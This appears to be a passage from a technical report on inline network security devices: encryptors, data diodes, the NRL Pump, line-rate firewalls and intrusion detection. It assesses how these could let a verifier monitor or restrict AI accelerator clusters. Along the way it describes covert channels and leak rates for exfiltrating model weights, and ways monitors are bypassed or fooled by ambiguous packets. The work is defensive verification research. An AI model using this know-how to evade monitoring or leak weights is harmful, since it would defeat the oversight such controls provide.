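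Packing saves a lot of bandwidth. Padding a 100-byte packet to 1,250 bytes makes it 12.5 times as large, whereas a single container of that size can hold about a dozen such packets. Packing doesn't help when there is little to send. If a link sends at a constant 100 Gb/s but its average load is 5 Gb/s, 95% of the traffic is filler, and the network carries 20 times as much as it needs to. This multiple is the constant rate divided by the average load, so the overhead is small on a busy link and grows as the load falls.

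The operator can choose a lower constant rate and accept delays. At 20 Gb/s, the same link would carry only four times its real traffic, but a 1-gigabyte burst would take 0.4 seconds to cross instead of 0.08, and anything behind it would have to wait. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets to constant timing because fake packets don't delay the real ones. They also describe a compromise called NetShaper, a box on the network path that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It gives a mathematical guarantee about how much an observer can learn, and the operator can accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for lower overhead.

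Constant-rate sending also blocks covert signals through packet size and timing, because the encryptor sends packets on its own clock. Those signals can carry more information than the header bits. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 packet sizes, each packet's size conveys up to 10 bits, compared with six for the priority field. Even with constant-rate sending, an observer still learns which two gateways are connected, and something more each time the operator changes the rate.

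### Signals that accelerator links need

The links between AI accelerators depend on similar signals. A switch has to read a packet's destination. A receiver has to report how much buffer space it has left, or data will arrive faster than the receiver can store it. In PCIe, the receiver does this by issuing "credits" to the sender as space becomes free. A receiver that gets a damaged packet also has to request another copy. If an encryptor encrypted all of these signals, the equipment on the other side couldn't use them. The designer can leave each signal readable or have the encryptor end it on one side and generate a new one on the other.

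Leaving signals readable creates a bypass, and on links this fast the bypass can carry a lot of data. A link carrying 1 terabyte per second in 250-byte packets would send 4 billion packets every second. One freely chosen bit per packet would leak 4 Gb/s, enough to carry the trillion-parameter model out in 33 minutes. A censor strict enough for an office network could therefore let far too much through on these links.

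Regenerating the signals is safer. Weissman and Levin did this with pings, which each side of their gateway answered separately. On an accelerator link, the device would issue its own credits and requests to resend damaged packets, so no value chosen on the red side would cross. It would have to keep a copy of each packet until the far end confirmed receipt. At 1 terabyte per second, that takes 1 megabyte of memory for every microsecond of round-trip delay. The device would also need to implement much of the link's protocol, which adds code to verify. Some timing information would still escape, because if the red side stopped accepting data, the device's buffer would eventually fill and the device would have to slow the black side down.

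Destinations are harder to hide. Between data centers, one gateway address can stand for thousands of machines. Inside a rack, each accelerator is an endpoint, so traffic through a switch on the black side would show which chips communicate and how much. That pattern probably reveals how the operator has divided a model among its chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network, it might also reveal something about the content. Sending data at a constant rate between every pair of chips would conceal the pattern, but the filler would use switch capacity needed for real data. The switch couldn't discard the filler because encryption would make it indistinguishable from real data.

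Some of this leakage might be useful to a verifier. If packet sizes can reveal the language of a phone call, the volume and timing of encrypted traffic might reveal whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, without exposing any tensors. The voice and chatbot studies only partly support this, because the senders were not trying to disguise their traffic and the researchers could collect as many labeled examples as they wanted. An operator trying to hide its activity could add filler or change the timing, as the defenses above do.

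The monitor's own reports are also a bypass, because they carry information derived from red data to an outside party. A simple censor could be very effective here if the reports have a fixed length and schedule. Even a malicious device, if limited to one 256-bit report an hour, would need more than three million years to leak the trillion-parameter model through the contents of its reports, though it could still leak an encryption key every hour. If the verifier needed longer reports in free text, somebody would have to read each one before it left, as the ACCAT Guard's watch officer did.

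## What does a data diode guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A data diode guarantees that no data passes through it in the forbidden direction, but it does not check data sent in the permitted direction. A diode suits networks that can do without a return path, whereas Rushby's censor narrowed a return path that the network needed.

### One light source and no way back

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023), written for the Dutch manufacturer Fox Crypto, makes public the design of one commercial diode. The diode is a small aluminum box between an upstream network, which sends, and a downstream network, which receives. Light arrives from upstream on an optical fiber, and a photocell turns it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box and drives a light source, which sends the data out on a second fiber. The downstream port has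 no light sensor, so nothing the receiving network does can produce a signal inside the box.

The diode contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker has no settings to change. Its policy is also much easier to verify than those of the other inline devices. An inspector has to examine an encryptor's cipher, keys, random numbers and any bypass, or a firewall's rules and all the software that interprets packets. For a diode, the inspector checks a few parts and where the light can go. A US laboratory that evaluated a diode from the Australian company Tenix repeated the manufacturer's functional tests but added none of its own because the device was so simple, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2005). The laboratory's attempts to break in focused on the tamper-resistant seals.

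Even this design could leak data upstream if someone on the downstream side could switch the diode's power on and off. The upstream port uses two fibers because it has to send some light back to the upstream equipment to establish the link. That light carries no downstream data, but switching the power would make it blink, and the blinking could carry a message. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that the downstream network cannot control.

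### What the missing return path costs

Most network protocols depend on replies. With TCP, which carries most web pages and files, the two computers exchange setup messages before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything that goes unacknowledged. A diode blocks these replies, so TCP can't work across it, but UDP can because it sends packets without waiting for a reply.

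Owners get around the problem by putting a proxy on each side, a computer that stands in for the one across the diode. The sending proxy accepts an ordinary TCP connection, acknowledges the data as if it were the destination, and forwards the data across the diode in a one-way format. The receiving proxy reassembles the data and opens a new connection to the real destination. An acknowledgment therefore confirms only that the sending proxy has the data. If a packet is lost after that, or the receiving proxy has crashed, no error report reaches the sender.

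The sending proxy must therefore add enough redundancy in advance to cover likely losses. It can send everything twice or use an error-correcting code that computes extra repair packets. Suppose a link loses 1% of its packets at random and the proxy sends data in batches of 100. Sending each packet twice doubles the traffic, and about one batch in 100 still arrives incomplete. With a code that adds 10 repair packets and can rebuild the batch from any 100 of the 110, fewer than one batch in 50 million fails, for only 10% more traffic. Real links can do worse than this because losses often come in bursts when a receiver's buffer overflows, and no code helps if the receiver is off for an hour.

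### The Pump

One compromise is to let only acknowledgments back out from the secret side. Software there can delay them in a meaningful pattern, which makes their timing a covert channel. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposes a way to limit that channel. The Pump, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between a less secret sender and a more secret receiver. It buffers each incoming message, sends the sender an acknowledgment, and forwards the message to the receiver. The receiver's acknowledgment goes only to the Pump, which then deletes its copy of the message.

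A buffer alone does not close the channel. When the buffer is full, the Pump cannot accept another message until the receiver takes one out, so the receiver again controls when the sender gets an acknowledgment. Malicious software could wait 1 millisecond to signal a 0 and 2 milliseconds to signal a 1. The number of signals that fit into a given time then grows like the Fibonacci numbers, and the channel can carry the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, about 0.69 bits per millisecond. Using more than two delays raises the limit to 1 bit per millisecond, or 1,000 bits per second.

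The Pump counters this by slowing the sender down before the buffer fills. It delays its acknowledgments so that the sender's average wait roughly matches a moving average of the receiver's recent response times. It draws each delay at random from an exponential distribution, so a single delay reveals little. To send a clear signal, the receiver would have to change its speed for many messages in a row. If neither end runs malicious software, the sender loses almost no speed, since it would gain nothing by sending messages faster than the receiver can handle them.

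Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/(*nT*) bits per unit of time, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds and *T* is the shortest time an acknowledgment can take, provided the moving average covers at least *n* messages. If *T* is 1 millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about 25,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key only 26 seconds.

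That bound rests partly on judgment. Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways to exploit the Pump. For one of them, shifting the average without ever filling the buffer, they wrote that a full analysis was "quite complicated" and that they "feel" the bound still holds. The exponential distribution also has no upper limit, but a real device has to time out eventually. With a limit, a delay longer than any random one would be an unmistakable signal. The slides for a later talk, *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, list the Pump's main problem as being very hard to analyze.

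The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Pump also needs trusted software, which a plain diode does not. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes one prototype that had ten cooperating processes, plus two for startup and recovery, on an operating system with a high security rating. The laboratory eventually built the Pump, but Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, looking back after more than ten years, report difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

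### What a diode lets through

A diode lets malware through like any other data. On a classified network that only imports data, malware that enters cannot send secrets back through the diode, but it can still delete or corrupt them. The Tenix evaluation covered only secrecy, not whether the less secret side could corrupt data on the other side or put its systems out of service. The evaluators also did not evaluate the proxies, which ran on commercial operating systems. A mistake in a proxy's configuration could stop useful work but could not reverse the flow of data.

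A diode that points outward protects a plant from outside commands but does not stop the sending proxy from exporting data it shouldn't. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, advises government agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity.

The diode must also be the only connection between the two networks. If there are several diodes, they must all point the same way, because two in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way link. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the term "anti-pattern" for one such arrangement, which has a diode in each direction and software on the trusted side that processes untrusted content and manages the exchange. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, also explains that a single diode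 followed by software checks falls short because the software that parses hostile data to make it safe may have flaws that the data can exploit.

The NCSC wants hardware, at a minimum, to verify the structure of untrusted content. Such verifiers are a standard part of cross-domain solutions, the controls that governments use to move data between networks with different levels of trust. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* datasheet describes one on a card the size of a small graphics card. A proxy on each side handles the ordinary network protocols and converts the data to a simple format. Logic circuits between the proxies check that numbers fall within set ranges and that text and lists do not exceed set lengths. The card has a separate verifier for each direction, and data cannot bypass them even if an attacker controls both proxies. For complex files, such as office documents, software first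 extracts the information, the verifier checks it, and software on the other side builds a new file from the result.

These checks can stop a malformed file from taking over the receiving computer, but, like Rushby's censor, they cannot detect a secret hidden in valid values.

Checking content also takes time. Everfox's card handles 1 Gb/s, and less when the data is complex. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe a hardware checker they built for JSON, a common text format for structured data, which reached about 10 Mb/s. Turning the checks on reduced bandwidth by at most 28%, so the prototype was slow even without them, and its speed is little guide to what a commercial checker could reach. They also doubt that the 10 Gb/s one manufacturer advertises for its diode system includes any content filtering.

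### Certificates and power plants

Data diodes are among the very few products to reach EAL7, the top level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Nextgov's *Network appliance to get highest-ever security rating* (2005) reports that Tenix's diode was the first product the US certification body certified at that level. The NSA did much of the analysis for the higher levels. sec-certs' *Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device, Gigabit Variant, Version 3.0* records an EAL7+ (EAL7 with extra requirements) certificate for a faster version, valid from 2006 to 2012. Later additions to that certificate include a rugged model for the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft.

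TÜV Rheinland certified the 1 Gb/s and 10 Gb/s versions of Fox Crypto's current diode at EAL7+ (EAL7 with additional requirements). The Danish manufacturer Arbit also has a 10 Gb/s diode at EAL7+. When Arbit first received the certificate, it announced that only two IT products in the world were listed at that level. The fastest of these diodes runs at a tenth of the speed of the fastest Type 1 encryptor whose certification is public. The optics probably don't limit the diodes' speed, since ordinary fiber links run much faster. Diode customers mostly send files, logs and sensor readings, and the proxies would also have to keep up with a faster link.

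Industrial plants use diodes mainly to send data out. Many plants keep a "historian", a database of readings from their equipment. The NCSC recommends copying it one way to a second database outside the control network, where office staff can query it without connecting to the machinery. During an attack, the plant can cut its other links and leave the diode running, so engineers outside can still see what is happening.

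Nuclear plants have the same need. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, recommends one-way methods, including analog connections, for passing data from a plant's operating systems to those used for maintenance and monitoring. Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, advises nuclear operators to replace at least one layer of firewalls with them. Its *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter* presents the gateways as a way to comply with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity guide, which the commission revised in February 2023.

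### Where a diode could fit in an AI data center

A diode cannot gate the links between AI accelerators, because those links need traffic in both directions. During training, each chip sends out partial results and receives the combined results back. When a model answers a question, chips that share the work also exchange intermediate results. Even when data flows only one way, the receiver has to send back flow-control credits and requests to resend damaged packets. A 10 Gb/s diode would also be too slow for a link that carries 1 terabyte per second, which is 800 times as fast.

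A diode is better used for reporting to a verifier. If an outward-pointing diode is the only connection between a data center's monitoring equipment and the verifier, the verifier cannot use that connection to attack the cluster or browse its files. The operator can confirm this by inspecting the diode, without trusting the verifier's software.

The diode does not limit what goes out. At 10 Gb/s, a compromised reporting computer could send the trillion-parameter model to the verifier in about 13 minutes, so the operator would still need a strict censor on the reports.

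Without a return path, a verifier who is missing a report cannot tell from the channel whether the diode lost it or the operator withheld it. Numbering the reports would reveal the gap, and sending each one many times, which is practical when reports are small, would make accidental loss an implausible excuse. The verifier would also need to use a separate channel or go in person to ask follow-up questions, for example to demand the originals behind Cankaya and colleagues' hashes.

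A diode could also feed copies of the cluster's traffic into an isolated room where the verifier's computers analyze them. Those computers could examine red data without being able to interfere with the cluster. The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for ordinary security monitoring, because logs and network recordings are hard to inspect before they enter the monitoring system. Some network-tap proposals add an optical splitter so that the prover can also watch the verifier's device. The findings would still have to leave the room, and that exit would need its own check.

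The third possible use is an import-only facility, where models and data can enter over the network but nothing can leave. Such a facility could store model weights or test a dangerous model, but it could not serve outside customers because it could not send them answers. It could also train a model, though using that model elsewhere would require an exception to the no-export rule. A diode would not detect a forbidden training run inside the facility, but it would make the trained model harder to take out.

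All of these uses depend on someone guarding the diode and the wiring around it. The Tenix evaluation assumed that authorized users were "non-hostile", and van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the site meets the stricter of the two networks' physical security requirements. Both assumptions can hold when an army guards its own secrets, but not when a suspected AI operator guards its own building. Even a perfectly working diode would therefore give little assurance to a verifier who could not check the wiring.

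## How did firewalls and packet inspection reach line rate?

Firewalls reached line rate, the full speed of a link, by making the decision about each packet very simple and sending the few hard cases to slower equipment. Unlike a data diode, a firewall has to read every packet, and on a fast link it has only a few nanoseconds to decide on each one.

### The time budget

The worst case for a firewall is an unbroken run of the smallest packets Ethernet allows. *Maximum Packet Rates for Full-Duplex Ethernet* (Karlin and Peterson, 2002) works out the timing from the Ethernet standard. The smallest frame takes up 576 bits on the wire, including the pattern that marks its start, and the sender must leave a gap of 96 bit-times before the next frame. A new frame can therefore arrive every 672 bit-times.

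| Link speed | Smallest packets per second | Time per packet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 1.49 million | 672 ns |
| 100 Gb/s | 149 million | 6.72 ns |
| 400 Gb/s | 595 million | 1.68 ns |
| 800 Gb/s | 1.19 billion | 0.84 ns |

A 3 GHz processor core completes about 20 clock cycles in 6.72 ns, and fetching one item from main memory takes many times longer. A device can still keep up by working on many packets at once, like an assembly line. A packet has to leave the device every 6.72 ns, but each one may spend much longer inside.

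Ordinary servers can filter packets at line rate if the rules are very simple. Haryachyy's *Tuning a VPP Data Plane to 100GbE Line Rate* describes a server that discarded about 140 million unwanted packets a second. Each core had 597 clock cycles available per packet, which implies that about 26 cores shared the work. The software used 346 of those cycles, mostly on moving packets rather than matching rules.

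Typical traffic is easier to handle than the worst case because the average internet packet is longer than 800 bytes, which gives a device about 66 ns per packet at 100 Gb/s. Some manufacturers rely on this. *Does Small Packet Forwarding Performance Matter in Data Center Switches?* (2021) notes that widely used switch chips, such as Broadcom's Trident, cannot forward 64-byte packets at line rate. It argues that this doesn't matter because the only common use for such small packets is internet phone calls, and filling a 3.2 Tb/s switch would take more than 100 million simultaneous calls. That is reasonable for an ordinary data center, but an owner could deliberately overload a monitoring device with small packets.

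### Headers, connections and rule tables

The earliest and simplest firewalls are stateless, which means they check each packet separately and read only its header. *Rosebud* (Khazraee, Forencich and colleagues, 2022) describes a modern example that blocks 1,050 listed addresses. Its circuit checks the first 9 bits of an address in one clock cycle and the next 15 in another. The firewall handled 200 Gb/s when packets were at least 256 bytes long.

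A stateful firewall keeps a table of current connections, so unlike a stateless one, it can tell whether an incoming packet answers a request from inside the network. *Hash-Based Designs for FPGA-Accelerated Parallel Stream Processing with Guaranteed Throughput* (Östgren, 2026) describes a simple stateful firewall that forwards every outgoing packet. It forwards an incoming packet only if the packet arrives within a set time of the last one it forwarded on the same connection.

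This small change makes the work much harder to divide up. Each packet can change the stored time, so the firewall has to process packets from the same connection in order. The table may also be too large for the fast memory on the chip. As *Just-in-Time Packet State Prefetching* (2024) explains, when a processor has to fetch a connection's record from slower memory, it puts the packet on hold, which reduces throughput.

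Under the rule, incoming packets that arrive close together while the firewall is waiting for a record will all pass or all fail. Östgren's design therefore keeps only the first and last arrival times and decides about the whole group when the record arrives. It handles up to 720 million packets a second and 32 million connections, of which 256,000 fit on the chip. Östgren estimates that the rate could fall to 415 million packets a second if the traffic kept forcing the firewall to use slower memory. The peak rate is enough for a 400 Gb/s link full of the smallest packets, but the worst-case rate is not.

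Long rule lists create another problem. Many rules contain wildcards, such as "any address in this range", and comparing a packet with thousands of such rules one at a time would take far too long. Ternary content-addressable memory (TCAM) compares the packet with all of them at once and returns the first match. Each bit of a TCAM entry can be 0, 1 or "don't care", and every entry has its own comparison circuit. These circuits make TCAM expensive and use a lot of power, so designers reserve it for rules that need wildcards.

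A firewall can store rules without wildcards in a hash table in ordinary memory and locate the matching rule with a short calculation on the packet's header. Kekely, Kekely and Kořenek (2020), in *General memory efficient packet matching FPGA architecture for future high-speed networks*, split such a table into blocks so that several packets could look up rules at once. Their design performed more than 3 billion lookups a second, enough for over 2 Tb/s, with room for more than 40,000 records. When too many packets need the same block, some must wait for the next clock cycle, so the speed depends partly on the traffic, as it does in Östgren's firewall.

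Manufacturers then put these steps into dedicated chips. In the usual layout, called match-action, one stage extracts the header fields, a second looks them up in tables, and a third forwards, changes or drops the packet. Software occasionally updates the tables but doesn't handle individual packets.

Stateful firewalls use a fast path and a slow path. The first packet of a connection takes the slow path to a general-purpose processor, which checks it against the full policy and adds an entry to the connection table. Later packets match that entry and take the fast path in hardware. This works well because most packets belong to connections the firewall has already approved.

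### Searching the contents of packets

An attack may be hidden in the data that follows a packet's header. Intrusion detection systems search this data for signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks. Intrusion prevention systems also block the packets that match. Snort, a widely used open-source system, has about 10,000 signatures in one of its standard sets.

In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a way to search for many patterns in a single pass. Their algorithm combines all the patterns into one network of states and moves to a new state with each character. If the patterns are "she" and "hers", the algorithm reports a match after reading "she", but also keeps track that "he" could be the start of "hers". It never has to reread the text, however many patterns there are.

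At 200 MHz, a circuit that reads one byte per clock cycle handles only 1.6 Gb/s. To reach 100 Gb/s, it would need to read about 64 bytes per cycle. Each pattern could then begin at any of those 64 bytes, and the obvious solution is to build 64 copies of the search circuit, one for each starting position.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) made this kind of parallel search practical outside specialized chips. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its clock is slower than an ordinary processor's, but it can perform thousands of small operations at once. Programmable switches process traffic at terabits per second using header fields and match-action tables that engineers define, but they have little memory for connection records and can do only simple calculations.

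Many signatures are regular expressions, which describe flexible patterns rather than fixed strings. Large sets of them easily exceed the capacity of any available FPGA, according to *Deep Packet Inspection in FPGAs via Approximate Nondeterministic Automata* (2019). The paper proposes a simplified hardware filter that passes every true match, along with some false ones, to software that checks them.

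### Pigasus

The best-known system of this kind is Pigasus, from Carnegie Mellon University. Zhao, Sadok and colleagues designed it to inspect 100 Gb/s of traffic with more than 100,000 simultaneous connections and 10,000 rules (*Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server*, 2020).

Earlier systems used the processor as the main component and an FPGA to speed up selected tasks. According to a blog summary of *Achieving 100Gbps intrusion prevention on a single server* (2020), that approach wouldn't have been enough to reach 100 Gb/s on one server. Pattern matching took more of Snort's time than any other task, but even an infinitely fast circuit for it would have raised Snort's speed to only 600 Mb/s per core, so reaching 100 Gb/s would still have taken 166 cores. Zhao and colleagues therefore made the FPGA the main component and used the processor to support it.

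1. The FPGA puts the packets of each connection in order, because an attack pattern may be split between two packets. Packets that arrive in order take a fast path, and the rest take a slower one.
2. The FPGA checks the headers against all 10,000 rules and searches the contents for the fixed strings in those rules.
3. If a rule might match, the FPGA sends the packet to the processor, which performs the full check, including regular expressions.

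The main constraint was the FPGA's fastest memory, which totaled only 16 MB. A direct copy of Snort's string-matching method would have needed about 25 MB. Pigasus needs about 2 MB because it starts with small filters that rule out most of the data, so it needs only a few copies of the larger tables to check the rest.

Pigasus ran at 100 Gb/s with one FPGA and an average of five processor cores. About 5% of packets reached the cores, and the system used 38 times less power than one with processors alone.

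The 100 Gb/s result has two limits. First, the fast path handles 25 million packets a second, which reaches 100 Gb/s only if packets are at least about 500 bytes long. With the smallest packets, the same packet rate would cover only about 17 Gb/s. Second, the design depends on most traffic being benign. Östgren reports that throughput can fall to 20–40 Gb/s on malicious traffic, because more packets get past the filters and need the full check.

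### Progress since Pigasus

Khazraee and colleagues moved Pigasus's matching circuits to a new framework and reached 200 Gb/s with packets of 800 bytes or more, assuming that separate hardware puts the packets in order. When software on the FPGA did the ordering, the system reached almost 100 Gb/s at 800 bytes and 166 Gb/s at 2,048 bytes. Östgren puts the original Pigasus's worst case at 20 Gb/s, and the faster version uses the same matching circuits, so it may be just as vulnerable to hostile traffic.

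*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) lists another FPGA system, Fidas, as having higher throughput and less delay than Pigasus. Software has also improved. In *Retina*, Wan, Gong and colleagues analyzed more than 100 Gb/s of real traffic on one server without special hardware. But Retina is for studying traffic, so it doesn't have to block anything before it passes.

For a control that must work even if its owner tries to defeat it, the most relevant advance is guaranteed speed. Östgren's pattern matcher searches for 4,711 fixed strings from Snort's rules at 103.4 Gb/s, whatever the traffic contains. It works by grouping possible matches that rule each other out. For example, if "abba" starts at one position, it can't also start at the next. At most one match in each group can occur, so one circuit can check the whole group.

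The matcher handles only fixed strings, so it is only one part of an intrusion detection system. Rebuilding it after a change to the pattern list takes up to 16 hours. The original Pigasus also needed a new FPGA configuration for each rule change, but Khazraee and colleagues' version can load new rules while it runs.

### What a commercial firewall can handle

Commercial firewalls slow down in the same way when they have to do more than check headers. The FortiGate 4801F is a large data center model from the American manufacturer Fortinet. Network Devices Inc., a reseller, lists these speeds:

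| Task | Throughput | Share of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Header checks, packets of 512 bytes or more | 3,100 Gb/s | 100% |
| Header checks, 64-byte packets | 930 Gb/s | 30% |
| IPsec encryption | 1,800 Gb/s | 58% |
| Intrusion prevention | 87 Gb/s | 2.8% |
| Threat protection | 75 Gb/s | 2.4% |
| Inspection of encrypted web traffic | 63 Gb/s | 2.0% |

The firewall can encrypt traffic about 20 times as fast as it can search it for attacks. Encryption is demanding, but it takes the same steps for every block of data, whatever the data means. Inspection depends on the meaning, so it is slower even with special hardware. Fortinet's *FortiGate 4800F Series Data Sheet* describes a dedicated chip that decrypts web traffic and makes a first pass for attack patterns, much as Pigasus's FPGA does.

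Inspecting encrypted web traffic is the slowest task in the table because the firewall has to set up one encrypted connection with the user's computer and another with the website, then decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt everything that passes between them.

The gap is smaller on cheap models. Fortinet's *Product Matrix* (2023) lists the small FortiGate 40F at 5 Gb/s for header checks and 600 Mb/s for threat protection, which is 12% of the header-check speed. The 4801F checks headers 620 times as fast as the 40F but is only 125 times as fast at threat protection. Dedicated chips have evidently made simple checks much easier to scale than complicated ones.

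Inspection also takes a lot of power. The closely related 4800F has the same inspection speeds and draws up to 1,918 watts, according to Network Devices Inc. The TACLANE chassis with two ES400 encryption modules draws a third as much and carries 800 Gb/s each way.

Speeds in practice can be lower than those on a data sheet. The header-check figures come from tests with packets of a single size, and the inspection figures are based on a particular mix of business traffic. A network with smaller packets or more suspicious content will get lower speeds.

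The 4801F also limits how many connections it can accept each second and how many it can hold at once. Without an additional license, it can accept 915,000 new connections a second, so the average connection would have to carry about 420 kilobytes for the firewall to reach 3.1 Tb/s. If connections carry less, the firewall will reach its limit on new connections while its links still have spare capacity. It can hold 280 million connections at once. At the maximum rate of new connections, the table would fill in about five minutes if none of them ended. The license raises the limits to 25 million new connections a second and 1.8 billion at once.

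### Which rules would be fast enough for AI links?

Fast firewalls depend on rules that take a small, fixed amount of work to check and need only the packet and perhaps one short record. Some possible rules for AI accelerator links meet both conditions.

A list of allowed endpoints would let an accelerator exchange data only with certain others. A rack of 72 accelerators has 5,112 possible pairs of sender and receiver, far fewer than the 40,000 records in Kekely and colleagues' table. Accelerators also tend to communicate with the same partners for long periods, so the limits on new connections would hardly matter.

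A byte quota is nearly as easy. The device adds each packet's length to a counter and stops the traffic when the total reaches the limit. Unlike the updates in a stateful firewall, these additions can happen in any order, so the device can combine several into one. A quota that covers many cables is harder to enforce because the devices have to share a total. Giving each cable its own allowance avoids that, though some of the allowance may go unused. Computing a hash of the traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway, also takes a fixed amount of work per byte.

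Even these rules would need very fast hardware. In the earlier example, a link carries 1 terabyte per second in 250-byte packets, which leaves 0.25 ns per packet and requires 4 billion lookups a second. That is more than Kekely and colleagues achieved on an FPGA. But the switches on such links already look up every packet's destination, so a dedicated chip should be able to check that destination against a list.

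Deciding whether traffic belongs to a forbidden training run is much harder. The answer may depend on how much computation thousands of chips have done over several weeks, and on what the operator has declared. A 250-byte packet might contain about 100 numbers from a tensor, and similar numbers could come from a permitted run. No short pattern marks them as forbidden the way a signature marks a known attack.

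Pigasus's filtering would not help much on links between AI accelerators. It works because about 95% of packets are clearly harmless, which leaves the processor only a few to check. During a training run, almost every packet on these links carries the same kind of data, so a filter would have to either clear nearly all of them or send nearly all of them to the processor, which could not keep up.

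One alternative is to have the fast device only count, hash or copy the traffic, and let slower computers analyze the records later. This could reveal a forbidden run, but probably not in time to block its first packets. The other alternative is to enforce a simple rule that makes such a run difficult, such as a cap on the bandwidth between groups of chips. A device could apply the cap at full speed, but the cap would also slow permitted work that needs as much bandwidth.

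## How are inline devices evaded or taken over?

An inline device that is fast enough for its link can still fail to enforce its policy. Attackers have sent traffic around such devices, sent traffic that the devices misinterpret, used encryption to hide content, and taken control of the devices. These failures are worse than the leakage described earlier, which happens while an encryptor works as designed.

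### Traffic that never reaches the device

In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a display of the reactor's most important safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, so there was no danger. The plant's firewall blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used, but the worm came in through a separate connection to the company's network that a contractor had set up behind the firewall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the incident in a notice to other plants that year, and Kevin Poulsen reported on it for SecurityFocus. The firewall worked correctly, but traffic could go around it, so it failed Anderson's first requirement, that the check must always be invoked.

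A modem on an office phone line or an unapproved wireless access point can have the same effect. Ordinary routing can too, because routers may switch to a path with no inline device if a cable fails.

Owners often don't know about all their connections. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, urges organizations to scan their networks for undocumented equipment. It covers edge devices, which are firewalls, routers and similar equipment that outsiders can reach at the boundary of a network.

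An AI data center is easier to search than a company with many offices, but its accelerators have built-in alternative routes. If a device guards only the scale-up links, data can still leave an accelerator through the host interface and travel over the scale-out network. That route is slower, which may make some forbidden uses impractical. A control that must stop all communication would need a device on every type of link.

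### Packets with two meanings

A device can also receive all the traffic but misinterpret it. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems that read a copy of a network's traffic. They argued that such a system has to predict what the destination will do with each packet, and that the packets alone don't contain enough information for that prediction.

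Suppose a monitor searches for the word "ATTACK". The attacker sends the word one letter per packet and adds an "X" in a packet with an error, which the destination discards. If the monitor doesn't check for that error, it reads "ATTXACK" and raises no alarm, while the destination receives "ATTACK". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. Making the monitor stricter creates the opposite problem, which they call evasion. If the monitor discards an "A" that the destination accepts, it reads "ATTCK", while the destination receives the whole word. The monitor therefore has to be exactly as strict as the destination.

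Destinations also differ in how they handle two packets that carry different data for the same position in a message. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, whereas Linux replaced it in some cases. A monitor would need a record of the operating system of every computer it protects, and it still couldn't detect when one of them had run out of memory and dropped a packet.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with up to 27 scripted variations of a known attack on web servers. All four detected the attack in its ordinary form, but none did when the sender split the packets into fragments, which is a standard feature of the internet protocol. One product, SessionWall-3, ignored invalid packets that fooled the other three. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because one product was a general monitoring toolkit and the researchers could test another only over the internet.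 But they concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four.

In the best-known reply, *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a "traffic normalizer", an inline device that rewrites traffic before it reaches the monitor so that it has only one possible meaning. In their example, an attacker sends two conflicting versions of each letter in a four-letter word. The monitor has 16 possible words to consider, and the number doubles with each further letter. The normalizer keeps the first version of each letter and overwrites the second, so the monitor and the destination receive the same word. Handley and colleagues checked the internet protocols field by field and found more than 70 such corrections.

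Normalization has several drawbacks. The device needs memory to keep track of unfinished messages, and an attacker can try to fill that memory. Some corrections also break legitimate tools. For example, each packet carries a limit on how many routers may forward it. Raising that limit ensures that the packet reaches its destination but disables traceroute, a common tool for diagnosing network faults. Finally, a normalizer that has just restarted has no record of what the two ends of an existing connection agreed on, so it may have to cut the connection or let it continue with less protection. An attacker can keep a connection open until a restart happens.

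Handley and colleagues' software processed 100,000 packets per second, which they thought was enough for a 100 Mb/s link in both directions. A 100 Gb/s link can carry more than a thousand times as many packets per second. Faster hardware would help, but the memory and restart problems would remain.

Monitors still misread traffic. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used monitors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, and found that attackers could still exploit overlapping data against all of them. Snort and Suricata let the owner specify how each protected computer handles overlaps, but their settings rely on studies from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle overlaps. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested overlaps among three pieces of data instead of two. Predictions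 of a system's behavior with three pieces, based on its behavior with two, were correct in only 25 of 61 cases.

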